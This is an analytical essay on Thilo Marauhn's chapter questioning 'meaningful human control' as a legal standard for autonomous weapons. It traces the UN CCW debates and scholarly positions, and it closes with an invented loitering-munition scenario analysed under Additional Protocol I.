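# Thilo Marauhn on "meaningful human control" and the politics of international law

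## The chapter, its author and the debate it joined

"Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law" is a twelve-page chapter by the German international lawyer Thilo Marauhn in Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer's *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018), a collection on the legal implications of new weapon technologies. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners argue that people must keep such control over the use of force. Marauhn asks whether lawyers can apply the phrase as a standard, as they apply the rules that protect civilians, or whether it is mainly political. The last section, on "contextual application of the law", suggests that he thinks lawyers should work with the existing law of armed conflict.

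Marauhn's background is in arms control and the law of war. According to the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, in its profile *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*, he wrote his doctorate on the legal basis for Germany's rejection of chemical weapons. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) profile, also titled *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*, states that he has been a professor of public and international law at Justus Liebig University Giessen since 2001 and has led PRIF's international law research group since 2016. Before the UN talks began, he worked on a 2010–2012 project on the legal containment of unmanned weapons. In 2017 he became president of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that can investigate alleged serious violations of the Geneva Conventions.

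Marauhn's third post, as professor by special appointment of international arms control law at Amsterdam Law School, appears to have ended. He was appointed in 2021 (University of Amsterdam, *Thilo Marauhn appointed extraordinary professor of international arms control law*, 2021). The Asser Institute hosted the chair, and in *Beyond traditional arms control* it invited the public to a roundtable on 24 September 2026 to mark the chair's "culmination". The same notice still listed his Giessen and Frankfurt posts as current. In the Asser Institute's *Interview arms control law chair Thilo Marauhn* (2022), he said that lawyers cannot solve the problem of arms control themselves but can give politicians instruments to use.

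### The weapons, the rules and the forum

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows Heyns's (2013) *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, the UN report that first brought the subject before governments. States had no agreed definition when the talks began, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) noted after a meeting of its own. It is hard to say exactly which weapons count as autonomous. In *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme*, Wegmann (2014) listed weapons already in service, including the American Phalanx gun, which finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft on its own. He asked whether such weapons are autonomous or merely automatic.

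International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all of them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out three duties for anyone who attacks. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 adds the weapons review, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. None of these provisions contains the words "human control".

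Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Campaigners often cite the CCW's fourth protocol (1995), which banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle.

### How the phrase entered the talks

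The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, brought the phrase into use. It had called for a ban on autonomous armed robots in March 2012. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British defence policy, it made the ban part of a broader demand for a positive obligation in international law that "individual attacks" be under meaningful human control.

Diplomacy then moved quickly. Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and on 15 November the CCW states agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), 44 states spoke publicly on the subject for the first time that year. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban and whose founders included Article 36. Her report is the fullest account of the expert meeting among the sources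 used here, but she wrote it as a partisan.

Eighty-seven countries attended the meeting, held from 13 to 16 May 2014. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN office in Geneva, opened it by asking delegates to keep the decision to end life "firmly under human control". In the speech, UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), he cited the laser ban as the example to follow. Speaking for Article 36 the same day, Laura Boillot asked states to turn a control that existing law already implies into an explicit legal requirement (*Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*).

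Delegates took up the phrase readily but used it differently. Norway used it to define the weapons at issue as systems that would search for and attack targets without any meaningful human control. The United Kingdom used it to describe its own policy, saying it had no plans for fully autonomous weapons and was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons. Germany asked what the phrase meant, and later suggested that it might not be a legal principle but could guide thinking. The Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. The United States kept to the wording of its own defence directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Wareham, only the United States and India seemed hesitant about the idea.

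The experts were split as well. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University warned that requiring meaningful human control could cast doubt on many weapons already in use. Heyns considered the concept a useful starting point for that stage of the debate. Only five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) called for an outright ban, so the others could use the phrase to express concern without committing themselves to one.

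Accounts differ on how much agreement there was. In *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that took part in the campaign, called meaningful human control the primary point of common ground, and Wareham used nearly the same words. The French chairman, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was more reserved, reporting that many speakers thought the notion could be useful for addressing autonomy and that others wanted further study. The account that best fits the national statements came from the German ambassador Michael Biontino, who summed up the technical session. He found a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always remain, but no clear definition of what it should look like.

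Part of the vagueness came from people shortening the phrase. Article 36 had asked for control "over individual attacks", but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase was spreading without those last words. Different speakers might then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These demands are very different, since a commander may have thorough control over when and where to deploy a weapon but none over which vehicle it strikes.

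### Marauhn's presentation in Geneva

Marauhn spoke on the third day, as the first of three experts in the second legal session. The CCW agenda (2014) listed his subject as "Responsibility and accountability". According to Wareham's summary, he covered both state responsibility and individual criminal liability, and regarded accountability as primarily a question of command and control rather than a technical one. The decisive moment for establishing responsibility was "the launching of the attack". No programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would escape humanitarian or criminal law.

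On that view, a weapon that picks its own target an hour after launch raises no new problem of principle, because somebody decided to launch it and that decision can be judged under the law.

David Akerson answered him from the floor for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another member of the campaign. In the statement, published by ICRAC (2014), he accepted that the law could attach accountability to the release of a weapon, but objected that an autonomous weapon makes further decisions after the last human one. He argued that people cannot foresee every condition a complex system will meet, so they cannot predict its behaviour even when nothing malfunctions. He added that machines increasingly write software, which weakens the reply that a human programmer remains in charge. Human Rights Watch also voiced serious doubts about accountability. Australia, by contrast, asked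 about command responsibility when an ordinary guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses, a problem that armies already have.

Akerson's objection leaves room for responsibility, since a court could still blame a commander for releasing a weapon whose behaviour no one could predict. But conviction would be harder, because criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not foresee a strike on civilians may have had neither. The objection also connects the dispute over accountability to the dispute over control. If responsibility attaches fully at launch, there is less reason to demand human control afterwards.

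### The Frankfurt (Oder) conference and the book

Nine months later, on 13 and 14 February 2015, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg held a conference called "Dehumanization of Warfare" at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). "Dehumanization" there covered every means of fighting that reduces human control, which let the organisers treat unmanned weapons and cyber operations together and ask whether existing international law could regulate both.

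Singer and Neugebauer (2015), in the conference report *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*, concluded that autonomous weapons fall under the same rules as conventional ones, that these rules govern them satisfactorily, and that no new rules were needed at the time. They reasoned that a weapon's lawfulness depends on whether the technology can meet the existing requirements, so a failure to meet them is a defect in the weapon rather than in the law. States must check this in the weapons review under Article 36. Singer and Neugebauer added that the use of any autonomous weapon involves some human act, even if a person only sets the area and the task or gives the order to deploy. For that reason they saw no special difficulty for international criminal law, which is close to what Marauhn had told the diplomats in Geneva.

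The discussions were less settled than this conclusion suggests. The first panel found existing law sufficient for "today's" systems, which were not fully autonomous. Participants doubted that the weapons review would keep immature technology off the battlefield, and some pointed to states that had ignored such limits before. The report calls the matter a *Glaubensfrage*, a question of belief. Speakers on criminal law thought prosecutors would find it hard to prove intent. Two panels produced ideas for new prohibitions, one on systems that can teach themselves something unforeseen and the other on systems so unpredictable that nobody could guarantee they would act lawfully.

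Singer and Neugebauer's own summary also contains two claims that are hard to reconcile. They wrote that a human act always lies behind the weapon, but also that this act is missing once technology reaches the stage of "man out of the loop", where no person takes part in the decision. They expected serious ethical concerns at that stage. They thought such concerns have no legal force of their own and can affect the law only through interpretation, though states might still ban certain systems for political reasons. Their finding of "no new rules" therefore applied to the technology of 2015 and did not rule out a later ban.

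The report covers "meaningful human control" itself only briefly. Its summary of the fifth and last panel records an unnamed speaker's view that the concept is unsuitable as a standard in humanitarian law. Marauhn's chapter is likewise in the fifth and last part of the book.

The organisers hoped to publish that book, edited by Heintschel von Heinegg and colleagues, in the first half of 2016, but Springer released the e-book on 28 December 2017 and the hardcover a month later. By then, a formal Group of Governmental Experts had replaced the informal meetings in Geneva. Several of the contributors were specialists in the law of war. Yoram Dinstein and William Boothby, who were listed on the first panel in the conference programme (Borders in Motion, *International Conference on the Dehumanization of Warfare*, 2015), wrote the opening chapters. In his, Boothby asks whether dehumanization creates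 a legal problem under Article 36 at all. Marauhn's chapter is the last before the editors' concluding remarks.

Bibliographies may list the chapter twice. PRIF's catalogue lists Marauhn (2019) under another title, *The Notion of Meaningful Human Control in Light of the Law of Armed Conflict*, but with the same book and pages, 207 to 218. The contents list of *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018) includes only the title with "the Politics of International Law", so the two entries almost certainly refer to one text. The later year may come from the paperback, which Springer published in June 2019.

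## Marauhn's case against the phrase as a legal standard

The other title, which appears in PRIF's catalogue entry for Marauhn, is the title of the talk he was due to give in Frankfurt (Oder). In the programme that Borders in Motion published, he was the last speaker on the last panel, and his was the only talk at the conference with "meaningful human control" in its title. The chapter almost certainly grew out of that talk, so the conference report is useful evidence of his views.

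Springer keeps the text of Marauhn's chapter behind a paywall. Only the title, section headings and page numbers are public, in the contents list of *Dehumanization of Warfare*. These show the order of his argument and how much space he gave each step, but not his reasons. Any account of his reasons has to be inferred from the conference report's summary of his panel, notes of his 2014 talk in Geneva and the rules his headings refer to. Later citations add little. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, lists the chapter among works that explore meaningful human control but attributes no argument to it.

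### Who said what on the last panel

Singer and Neugebauer name no speakers in their summary of the panel. They end it with the claim that humanitarian law is made for people and can be applied only if the weapons they use are predictable. On this view, a machine that acts unpredictably escapes any legal assessment that presupposes human action, so states could ban systems whose lawful conduct nobody can guarantee. The summary also includes the claims that meaningful human control, by contrast, is not a useful standard in humanitarian law, and that the existing law has enough rules, even for situations spread out in time and place.

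Each of these claims except the ban matches one of Marauhn's headings, but some can be credited to him more safely than others. The summary seems to follow the order of the programme. It begins with the technological enhancement of soldiers, which was Jan Kleffner's subject, then covers criminal law, which was Paola Gaeta's, and ends with meaningful human control, which was Marauhn's. The third speaker was Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva, and the passage on predictability and the ban appears roughly where his contribution would. According to Wareham, Sassòli had also called predictability imperative at the Geneva meeting nine months earlier. So the last two claims, on the phrase and on the sufficiency of existing law, are probably Marauhn's, while the ban may well have been Sassòli's idea. The programme was written before the conference, however, and the speaking order could have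 changed on the day.

### The politics of terminology

Marauhn's first section, "The Politics of Terminology", is his longest. It takes up about four of the twelve pages, as much as the next two sections together. The heading shows that he treated the choice of words as a political matter. The panel summary gives the conclusion that the phrase cannot serve as a yardstick, but it gives no reason.

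A yardstick in this sense is a test that a military lawyer can apply to a set of facts to get an answer. Suppose a computer picks out targets and an officer presses a button to approve each one. Boutin writes that it is unclear whether approving targets, or being able to override an attack, would meet the threshold for meaningful human control. The narrower question under Additional Protocol I is whether those who planned or decided on the attack did everything feasible to verify that the target was a military one. That may be hard to answer in a given case, but a lawyer knows what evidence to look for.

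The wording is also political because the definition determines which weapons are allowed. Mauri's doctoral thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law* (2019), distinguishes a narrow reading of the phrase from a broad one. On the narrow reading, a person must deliberate over every attack, which rules out most of what makes a weapon autonomous. On the broad reading, people can exercise control by designing a reliable and predictable system, and many autonomous weapons would meet the standard. A lawyer who applied the phrase before states had chosen between these readings would be making the choice for them.

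The proportionality rule, which forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, is also vague, so vagueness alone cannot be the whole objection. But states put that rule in a treaty and armed forces have applied it for decades, whereas "meaningful" had no treaty or comparable practice to clarify it when Marauhn wrote. If this difference is what matters, the objection is to the phrase as it stood then, and a treaty that defined it would remove much of the difficulty.

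### Time and place

The second step, "Time and Place as Challenges of Targeting" (pages 212–214), concerns the gap between a human decision and its effect.

A soldier who fires a rifle decides and acts in one moment, at a target in view. A drone pilot may be thousands of kilometres away but still sees the target by camera when firing. A soldier who lays a landmine is at the spot, but the mine may explode weeks later under someone the soldier never saw. An autonomous weapon can combine distance in space with distance in time. Its commander decides on an area, a period and a type of target, and the weapon later finds a particular object within those limits. Mauri describes the person as cut off from the specific decision both geographically and in time.

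This is a problem for targeting law because its rules refer to particular moments. Under Additional Protocol I, whether an object is a military target depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". The duty to call off an unlawful attack likewise depends on what emerges during the attack. A loitering munition, for example, circles over an area until a target appears. A commander might launch one at noon against enemy radars in open country. If it finds a radar at three o'clock, but refugees have since camped beside it, the commander's judgment about civilian harm, which was sound at noon, is now wrong.

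The panel answered that existing law contains sufficient rules for such cases. This closely matches Marauhn's heading and fits the emphasis he had placed in Geneva on the launch of the attack. If the law judges commanders at launch, it can take into account what they should have expected over the whole flight. Three hours over open country may be defensible even if three days near a main road are not. Limits on time and area then follow from the duty to take precautions, without a separate concept to justify them. Israel made a similar point in Geneva. Wareham reports that its delegation said people could simplify a weapon's surroundings by restricting its territory, targets and tasks, and could program it to wait for human input when a situation was unclear.

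The duty to cancel is harder to fit in. It applies when a problem "becomes apparent", which can't happen if nobody is watching the weapon. The summary does not list the rules it refers to, so it is unclear whether the panel thought a commander must keep watch or must give the weapon some means of stopping itself. The United States raised the second possibility in Geneva, suggesting that a self-deactivation feature might reduce harm where communications had failed.

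The step matters for Marauhn's conclusion because distance in time and place is the most obvious reason to think that autonomous weapons leave a gap in the law. If the existing rules already cover the launch, the phrase has less of a gap to fill. Campaigners partly agreed. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, repeated that existing law implies human control and said that current practice already involves an expectation of human control over when, where and how weapons are used.

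### Predictability and intent

The third heading, "Cognition (Predictability) and Volition (Intent) as Elements of Human Control", is the most informative. Here Marauhn divided human control into two elements rather than dismissing it. These are what a person knows about what the weapon will do and what the person wants to happen. German criminal lawyers traditionally define intent as knowing and wanting, and Marauhn may have taken the pair from them.

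Predictability matters because people can obey a legal rule only if they can foresee roughly what their actions will cause. The proportionality rule, for example, forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, so the commander must form an expectation. With an ordinary bomb, the commander can base it on the size of the blast, the bomb's accuracy and what is known about the people nearby. If nobody can forecast a weapon's behaviour, the commander has no basis for an expectation, and so cannot really comply with the rule or knowingly break it. This is presumably what the panel meant by saying that unpredictable machines escape a law built on human action. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the international lawyer Robin Geiss (2016) similarly told the CCW experts that traditional models of accountability presuppose some control or foresight, and that greater autonomy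 reduces both.

The Geneva meeting had not settled how much predictability is enough. Sassòli called predictability imperative but added that every weapon can malfunction. France asked him what "predictable" meant and to what degree autonomous weapons were predictable. The ICRC asked how anyone could adequately test a weapon without being able to predict its effects. Heather Roff, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, took the strongest position. According to Wareham, she argued that autonomous systems behave probabilistically by definition and are therefore unpredictable, and that effective control over them is impossible. Israel, by contrast, thought such weapons might be more predictable than people.

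Roff's argument would also count against artillery shells, which scatter probabilistically but which armies use lawfully because they know how wide the scatter is. A commander needs a well-founded estimate of how often a weapon goes wrong, and in what ways, under conditions like those of the planned attack. A weapon that hits the wrong object in one case out of a hundred can be predictable in this sense, while one that performed perfectly in desert trials may be unpredictable in a city. On this reading, predictability depends on the weapon, the place and the testing, so no one could certify a weapon as predictable once for every use.

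The second element is intent. In the part of the summary that is probably Gaeta's, the panel found one advantage for prosecutors, which is that a person who hands the decision to a machine remains linked to the outcome through everything the machine does afterwards. Proving intent is again the obstacle. The panel placed the difficult cases on the border between *dolus eventualis*, where a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it, and recklessness, where a person takes an unjustified risk. Boutin reports that some lawyers would extend the war crime of attacking civilians to operators who foresee and accept such a risk, but she thinks convictions could be very difficult under current law.

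This section of the argument gives human control a meaning that lawyers can apply, since they can investigate what a commander knew and intended, as courts do in other cases. The heading does not show whether Marauhn thought control consisted only of knowledge and intent.

The predictability point also limits the case for existing law. If the law assumes that weapons are predictable, it cannot be fully sufficient for unpredictable ones. The two halves of the panel's view are consistent only if existing rules govern predictable weapons and something else, such as a ban, deals with the rest.

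### Value judgments

The fourth section, "Value-Based and Discretionary Decision-Making?", is about a page long and is about whether a machine can exercise the discretion that the law leaves to commanders. Some targeting decisions are largely matters of fact, such as whether an object is a tank. Others, above all those on proportionality, require a person to weigh things that have no common measure, and two reasonable commanders may weigh them differently.

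Speakers on the conference's first panel questioned whether any artificial agent could ever do the weighing that proportionality requires. The last panel thought a ban on unpredictable systems especially warranted as long as nobody could translate such weighing into the binary language of computers. Singer and Neugebauer listed "value-based decision making", in English in their German text, among the challenges the conference had identified, and left it as a question for further research. The phrase closely matches Marauhn's heading, but other speakers had raised the same issue, so the wording cannot be confidently traced to him. The question mark in his heading suggests that he left the matter at least partly open.

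Sassòli had been more optimistic in Geneva, where he argued that autonomous weapons would one day be better able to evaluate military advantage and the risk to civilians. The technical premise about binary language also looks dated now. Current AI systems learn from examples, so no programmer has to write rules for weighing military advantage against that risk. But this does not show that their judgments would meet the law's requirements, or that a commander could predict when they would not.

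A commander can also avoid the problem by doing all the weighing before launch and confining the weapon to a place where the result will not change. The machine then has no value judgment to make. For example, the United Kingdom said in Geneva that a system unable to comply with humanitarian law in general might still be usable where no civilians were present, though only with a high level of human oversight.

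### Applying the law in context

Marauhn's own proposal comes last, under the heading "Meeting the Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems by Contextual Application of the Law". The section and the list of references both begin on page 217, so he had less than a page for it and, whatever he proposed, cannot have worked it out in detail.

The heading expresses a general preference for existing law but adds the word "contextual", meaning that the same rule gives different answers in different settings. Speakers on the conference's third panel, for example, saw hardly any practical difficulty in meeting the rules on distinction and proportionality at sea, where military targets tend to be isolated. A weapon that meets both rules there could fail them in a crowded town. A general formula about human control would have to be strict enough for the town without being too strict at sea, whereas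 the existing duties adjust to the setting because they depend on what an attacker can expect and what is feasible.

This is the strongest support for the conclusion in the known parts of the argument, but someone has to judge the context, and in war that is usually the state using the weapon. Australia asked in Geneva whether states could reach different conclusions about whether a system was autonomous and how it would be used. They plainly could, and a contextual approach gives an outsider few grounds for judging between them.

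### Does he reject new treaty rules?

Rejecting the phrase does not commit Marauhn to opposing a new treaty. The panel's claim concerned what lawyers can use as a standard in humanitarian law. Whether states should agree on a new prohibition is a separate question, and they could draft one without mentioning meaningful human control, as the suggested ban on unpredictable systems would have done. Singer and Neugebauer report that suggestion immediately before the rejection of the phrase and join the two with "by contrast", as though the ban were the more promising idea. If both points came from Marauhn, he was open to new law in 2015, but if the ban was Sassòli's idea, the passage shows only that the two positions are compatible.

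The last heading points the other way, since a lawyer who believes that applying existing law can meet the challenges has less reason to want new rules. But even that belief would not settle the matter, because states sometimes ban a weapon whose use the general rules already restrict, as they did with chemical weapons, the subject of Marauhn's doctorate. Belarus made the political version of this point in Geneva, arguing that if delegates simply accepted that the relevant rules existed, there would be nothing left to discuss, and one might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties.

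Marauhn very probably held that the phrase was not a legal standard. He probably also thought that existing law could deal with the autonomous weapons expected at the time. The evidence does not show whether he would have supported a treaty banning some of them.

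## The case for a legal requirement, and whether existing law already meets it

The campaigners who brought "meaningful human control" into the debate never presented it as a finished legal standard. In its 2013 commentary on British policy, Article 36 conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require such control over every attack, and gave this as a reason for a new treaty. When critics called the word "meaningful" vague, Article 36 (2016) replied in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states agreed on what it consisted of. In its view, the adjective only signals that something still needs defining. Article 36 thus largely grants Marauhn's probable objection that lawyers cannot apply the phrase as it stands. This leaves open whether states need to define the phrase or whether the law already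 contains everything they would put into the definition.

### Control over each attack

The group's 2013 paper listed three requirements. Those planning an attack must have information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects there and why any particular object was suggested as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. The 2016 paper reorganised and expanded the list. Its requirements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with some possibility of stepping in later, and accountability.

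*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) explained the same elements at more length. Roff had told the 2014 meeting in Geneva that effective control over autonomous weapons was impossible. Two years later, she and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, set out conditions for it. For example, a weapon should fail safely, and its operator should be able to find out what goals it is pursuing.

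Roff and Moyes's legal argument depends on the word "attack". Additional Protocol I places its main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and these duties can bind only people. Each attack needs a specific military target and a judgement about civilian harm in the circumstances at the time. Roff and Moyes conclude that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person has judged and ordered the next one.

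Nobody has settled how large an attack can be. A single attack may include many strikes on many objects, and the treaty sets no limit in kilometres or hours. A commander who sends a weapon after a group of tanks in one valley is plainly making one attack. If the weapon hunts tanks across a whole province for a week, the commander might still call it one attack, judge it once at the start and claim to have followed every rule. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way until the human judgement behind an attack is too general to protect civilians. The weapons review would not prevent this, because the reviewers would apply the same broadened meaning. If the fear is justified, civilians could lose much of the law's protection even while armies complied with its wording.

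Article 36 does not object to every weapon that picks its own target. Its *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses sensor-fused shells, which search a small area for something like the heat of a tank engine and strike the first match. The sensor could mistake a tractor or a school bus for a tank. But the commander chooses the search area shortly before launch and the shell acts alone only briefly, so the commander can know what else is in the area. The 2016 paper argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search means less control. Neither paper gives a numerical limit, and Roff and Moyes accept that where to draw the line is a political choice.

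### Why the required control might vary

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, tried to derive the missing content from three reasons people give for wanting human control. The first is compliance. Systems that learn from data can make bizarre errors that a person would easily notice, so someone must act as a fail-safe and stop a malfunction before it harms civilians. The second is accountability. Intent is hard to prove when a machine picks the target, so control must leave some person legally answerable. The third is human dignity, which requires a moral agent to make decisions about life and death because people facing a machine cannot appeal to a shared humanity. On this account, control is meaningful if it serves all three purposes.

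No single arrangement does this for every weapon. Letting commanders exercise all their control at the planning stage might suit an attack on a known bunker, but would be too loose for a weapon that searches for its own targets. A rule that required a person to choose each target would be too strict for Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want rules that take account of the mission, where it happens and how the weapon works.

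They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level of human control, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects the target but cannot attack until a person approves. At the fourth, it attacks unless a supervisor vetoes the strike, and at the lowest, people only set the mission. The two highest levels would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. A supervisor's veto might be enough for purely defensive systems, and a person's approval might be enough where planners had already chosen the target. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they favour the stricter levels.

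This resembles the "contextual application" in Marauhn's last heading, since both make the answer depend on the setting. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would have states agree in advance on the settings that justify less control, rather than leave the assessment to the state using the weapon. That would give outsiders something to check. Governments would also have to negotiate a list of exceptions, weapon by weapon, when they have struggled to agree on a definition.

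### If machines follow the rules better than people

Most of these arguments weaken if autonomous weapons become more accurate and reliable than soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept that this may happen and still argue for human control. They mean control in the narrow sense that a person can intervene in the actual targeting decision while the weapon is engaging its target.

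Their argument relies on the law of war permitting soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but never obliging them to. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who discussed George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers, but he didn't feel like it. An autonomous weapon that followed the law perfectly would have fired, and many such weapons might use force against every lawful target they could find.

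Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on the possibility that a person could choose not to attack, even on a whim. They connect this possibility to the dignity of the attacker, who remains more than an instrument, and of the person under attack, who can still hope to be spared. They do not rely on compassion, since soldiers also act from anger and cruelty.

Older weapons pose a problem for this argument. Nobody can spare the people beneath an artillery shell once it has been fired, and the crew who fired it may never have seen them. The gunners chose to fire at a particular place and moment, but so did the commander who launched an autonomous weapon. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it grows with the time between launch and strike. The authors accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that weapons programmed to show restraint would weaken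 it.

Shany and Shereshevsky also disagree with other supporters of human control about what counts as control. In their view, a soldier who habitually follows an AI system's recommendations keeps enough agency for their purposes, because the soldier still has the formal ability to refuse. Article 36, however, starts from the premise that someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. A treaty that contained only the phrase "meaningful human control" would not resolve this disagreement.

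Shany and Shereshevsky identify no rule of humanitarian law that explicitly requires meaningful human control, and they find it difficult to argue that the law now forbids autonomous weapons. Some support might come from the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where specific rules are lacking. But states may ignore duties that lawyers derive from such general principles, and lawyers on the other side could use the equally general principle of military necessity to justify more violence. Shany and Shereshevsky would therefore prefer a new treaty rule.

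They think human rights law offers a firmer basis. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not put into operation autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless their use was shown to conform with that right. Humanitarian law usually takes priority on the battlefield because it is more specific. But the authors argue that it does not address this aspect of dignity, just as it largely does not address data protection, so human rights law can fill the gap. They admit that states may not accept this and that the committee raised questions without answering them. Even on this sympathetic reading, existing law at most arguably requires human control.

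### Control before and after launch

Lawyers who rely on existing law often accept that people must control weapons but dispute when and how they must do it. McFarland (2018), in *Autonomous weapons and human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, argues that people exercise control through software. Programmers write the process by which a weapon selects targets, and a commander decides to activate it knowing that an attack may follow, so the weapon's computer carries out decisions people made earlier. On this view, meaningful human control means whatever measures, human or technical, keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. Only some operations require a person to supervise the weapon.

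McFarland also separates control from arguments about dignity. He suggests that if people find those arguments persuasive, states could require a minimum of human involvement for its own sake. This is a good reply to Shany and Shereshevsky, who are less concerned with whether the weapon does what its commander intended than with whether a person is there who can change their mind.

His account is less convincing about individual attacks. A programmer controls how a weapon behaves in general but knows nothing about the village it will fly over years later. McFarland acknowledges that commanders might come to make "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave individual targets to the software, which is very close to what Article 36 fears. Learning systems are a further difficulty, because developers specify how they learn without specifying each decision. When a reader of the blog raised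 this, McFarland answered that developers would have to keep learned behaviour within tested limits, but he left open whether each significant new behaviour would need another legal review.

Van den Boogaard and Roorda (2021), in *'Autonomous' Weapons and Human Control*, consider the whole military operation. They accept that the law requires control over the effects of force, but argue that people can exercise it through decisions before, during and even after a weapon's use. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, had already treated the alliance's procedures for planning attacks as a way to ensure human control. Before launch, for example, planners can choose the target type, the area and the munition. Afterwards they can examine the damage and change the next mission, although this comes too late for anyone already harmed. Van den Boogaard and Roorda cite Marauhn's chapter three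 times, once for the page containing his own proposal. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that limits on deployment can establish control without anyone overseeing the weapon as it operates.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that, once conditions change during a search, the state may owe civilians a duty of care that its personnel can no longer carry out.

### An invented example: four hours over farmland

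In an invented case, an army wants to destroy three mobile air-defence radars before an air raid. Intelligence places them somewhere in 100 square kilometres of farmland. A commander launches three loitering munitions, which will search the area for up to four hours and dive on anything that emits the right signal. No civilians are in the area at launch. In the third hour, several hundred people fleeing a nearby town enter it on foot.

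Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I apply from the planning stage. Article 51 requires an attack to be directed at a specific military target. Three known radars probably qualify even if the commander does not know their exact positions, but "anything that might be transmitting" probably would not. Article 57 requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the targets, which includes finding out whether a civilian airfield or weather station uses a similar signal. The commander's forecast of civilian harm must cover all four hours of the search. If the town was likely to empty that afternoon, a two-hour search might be lawful and a four-hour one unlawful. The commander must also choose among the feasible means of attack with a view to sparing civilians, which favours a munition with a camera and a data link.

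The refugees' arrival does not by itself make a strike unlawful. Legality depends on how many civilians are near a radar when a munition dives, and whether the expected harm to them is excessive. If the warhead endangers anyone within 200 metres, the danger zone around each radar covers about 0.13 square kilometres, roughly one eight-hundredth of the search area. The real risk is higher than that fraction suggests, because radar crews and refugees are both likely to use the roads.

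If many of the refugees stop beside one radar, so that striking it would clearly cause excessive harm, the legal result depends on what the commander could foresee and what equipment the army had.

| Circumstances | Articles 51 and 57 | Article 36's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The commander should have foreseen the refugees' arrival | The four-hour launch was probably unlawful | Too little control, because the commander had poor information about the area |
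| Nobody could foresee it, but an operator sees the refugees through a data link | The operator must call off the strike | The operator must step in |
| Nobody could foresee it, and the commander chose a munition without a link although a suitable one with a link was available | Probably a breach of the duty to choose means that spare civilians | Probably too little control |
| Nobody could foresee it, and the army had no munition with a link | Probably no breach | Probably too little control, because nobody could step in during a long search |

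The two tests differ only in the last case. The duty to cancel an attack does not help there, because nobody can see the refugees. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and a lawyer could argue that this forbids a four-hour search with a weapon that nobody can recall. But most of the article's specific duties depend on what is feasible, and this army had no link to use. The criteria proposed by the group Article 36 do not depend in the same way on the equipment an army has. Even so, the group wrote only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" in longer operations. Roff and Moyes would also allow another system to intervene, so a munition that aborted by itself on detecting a crowd might pass.

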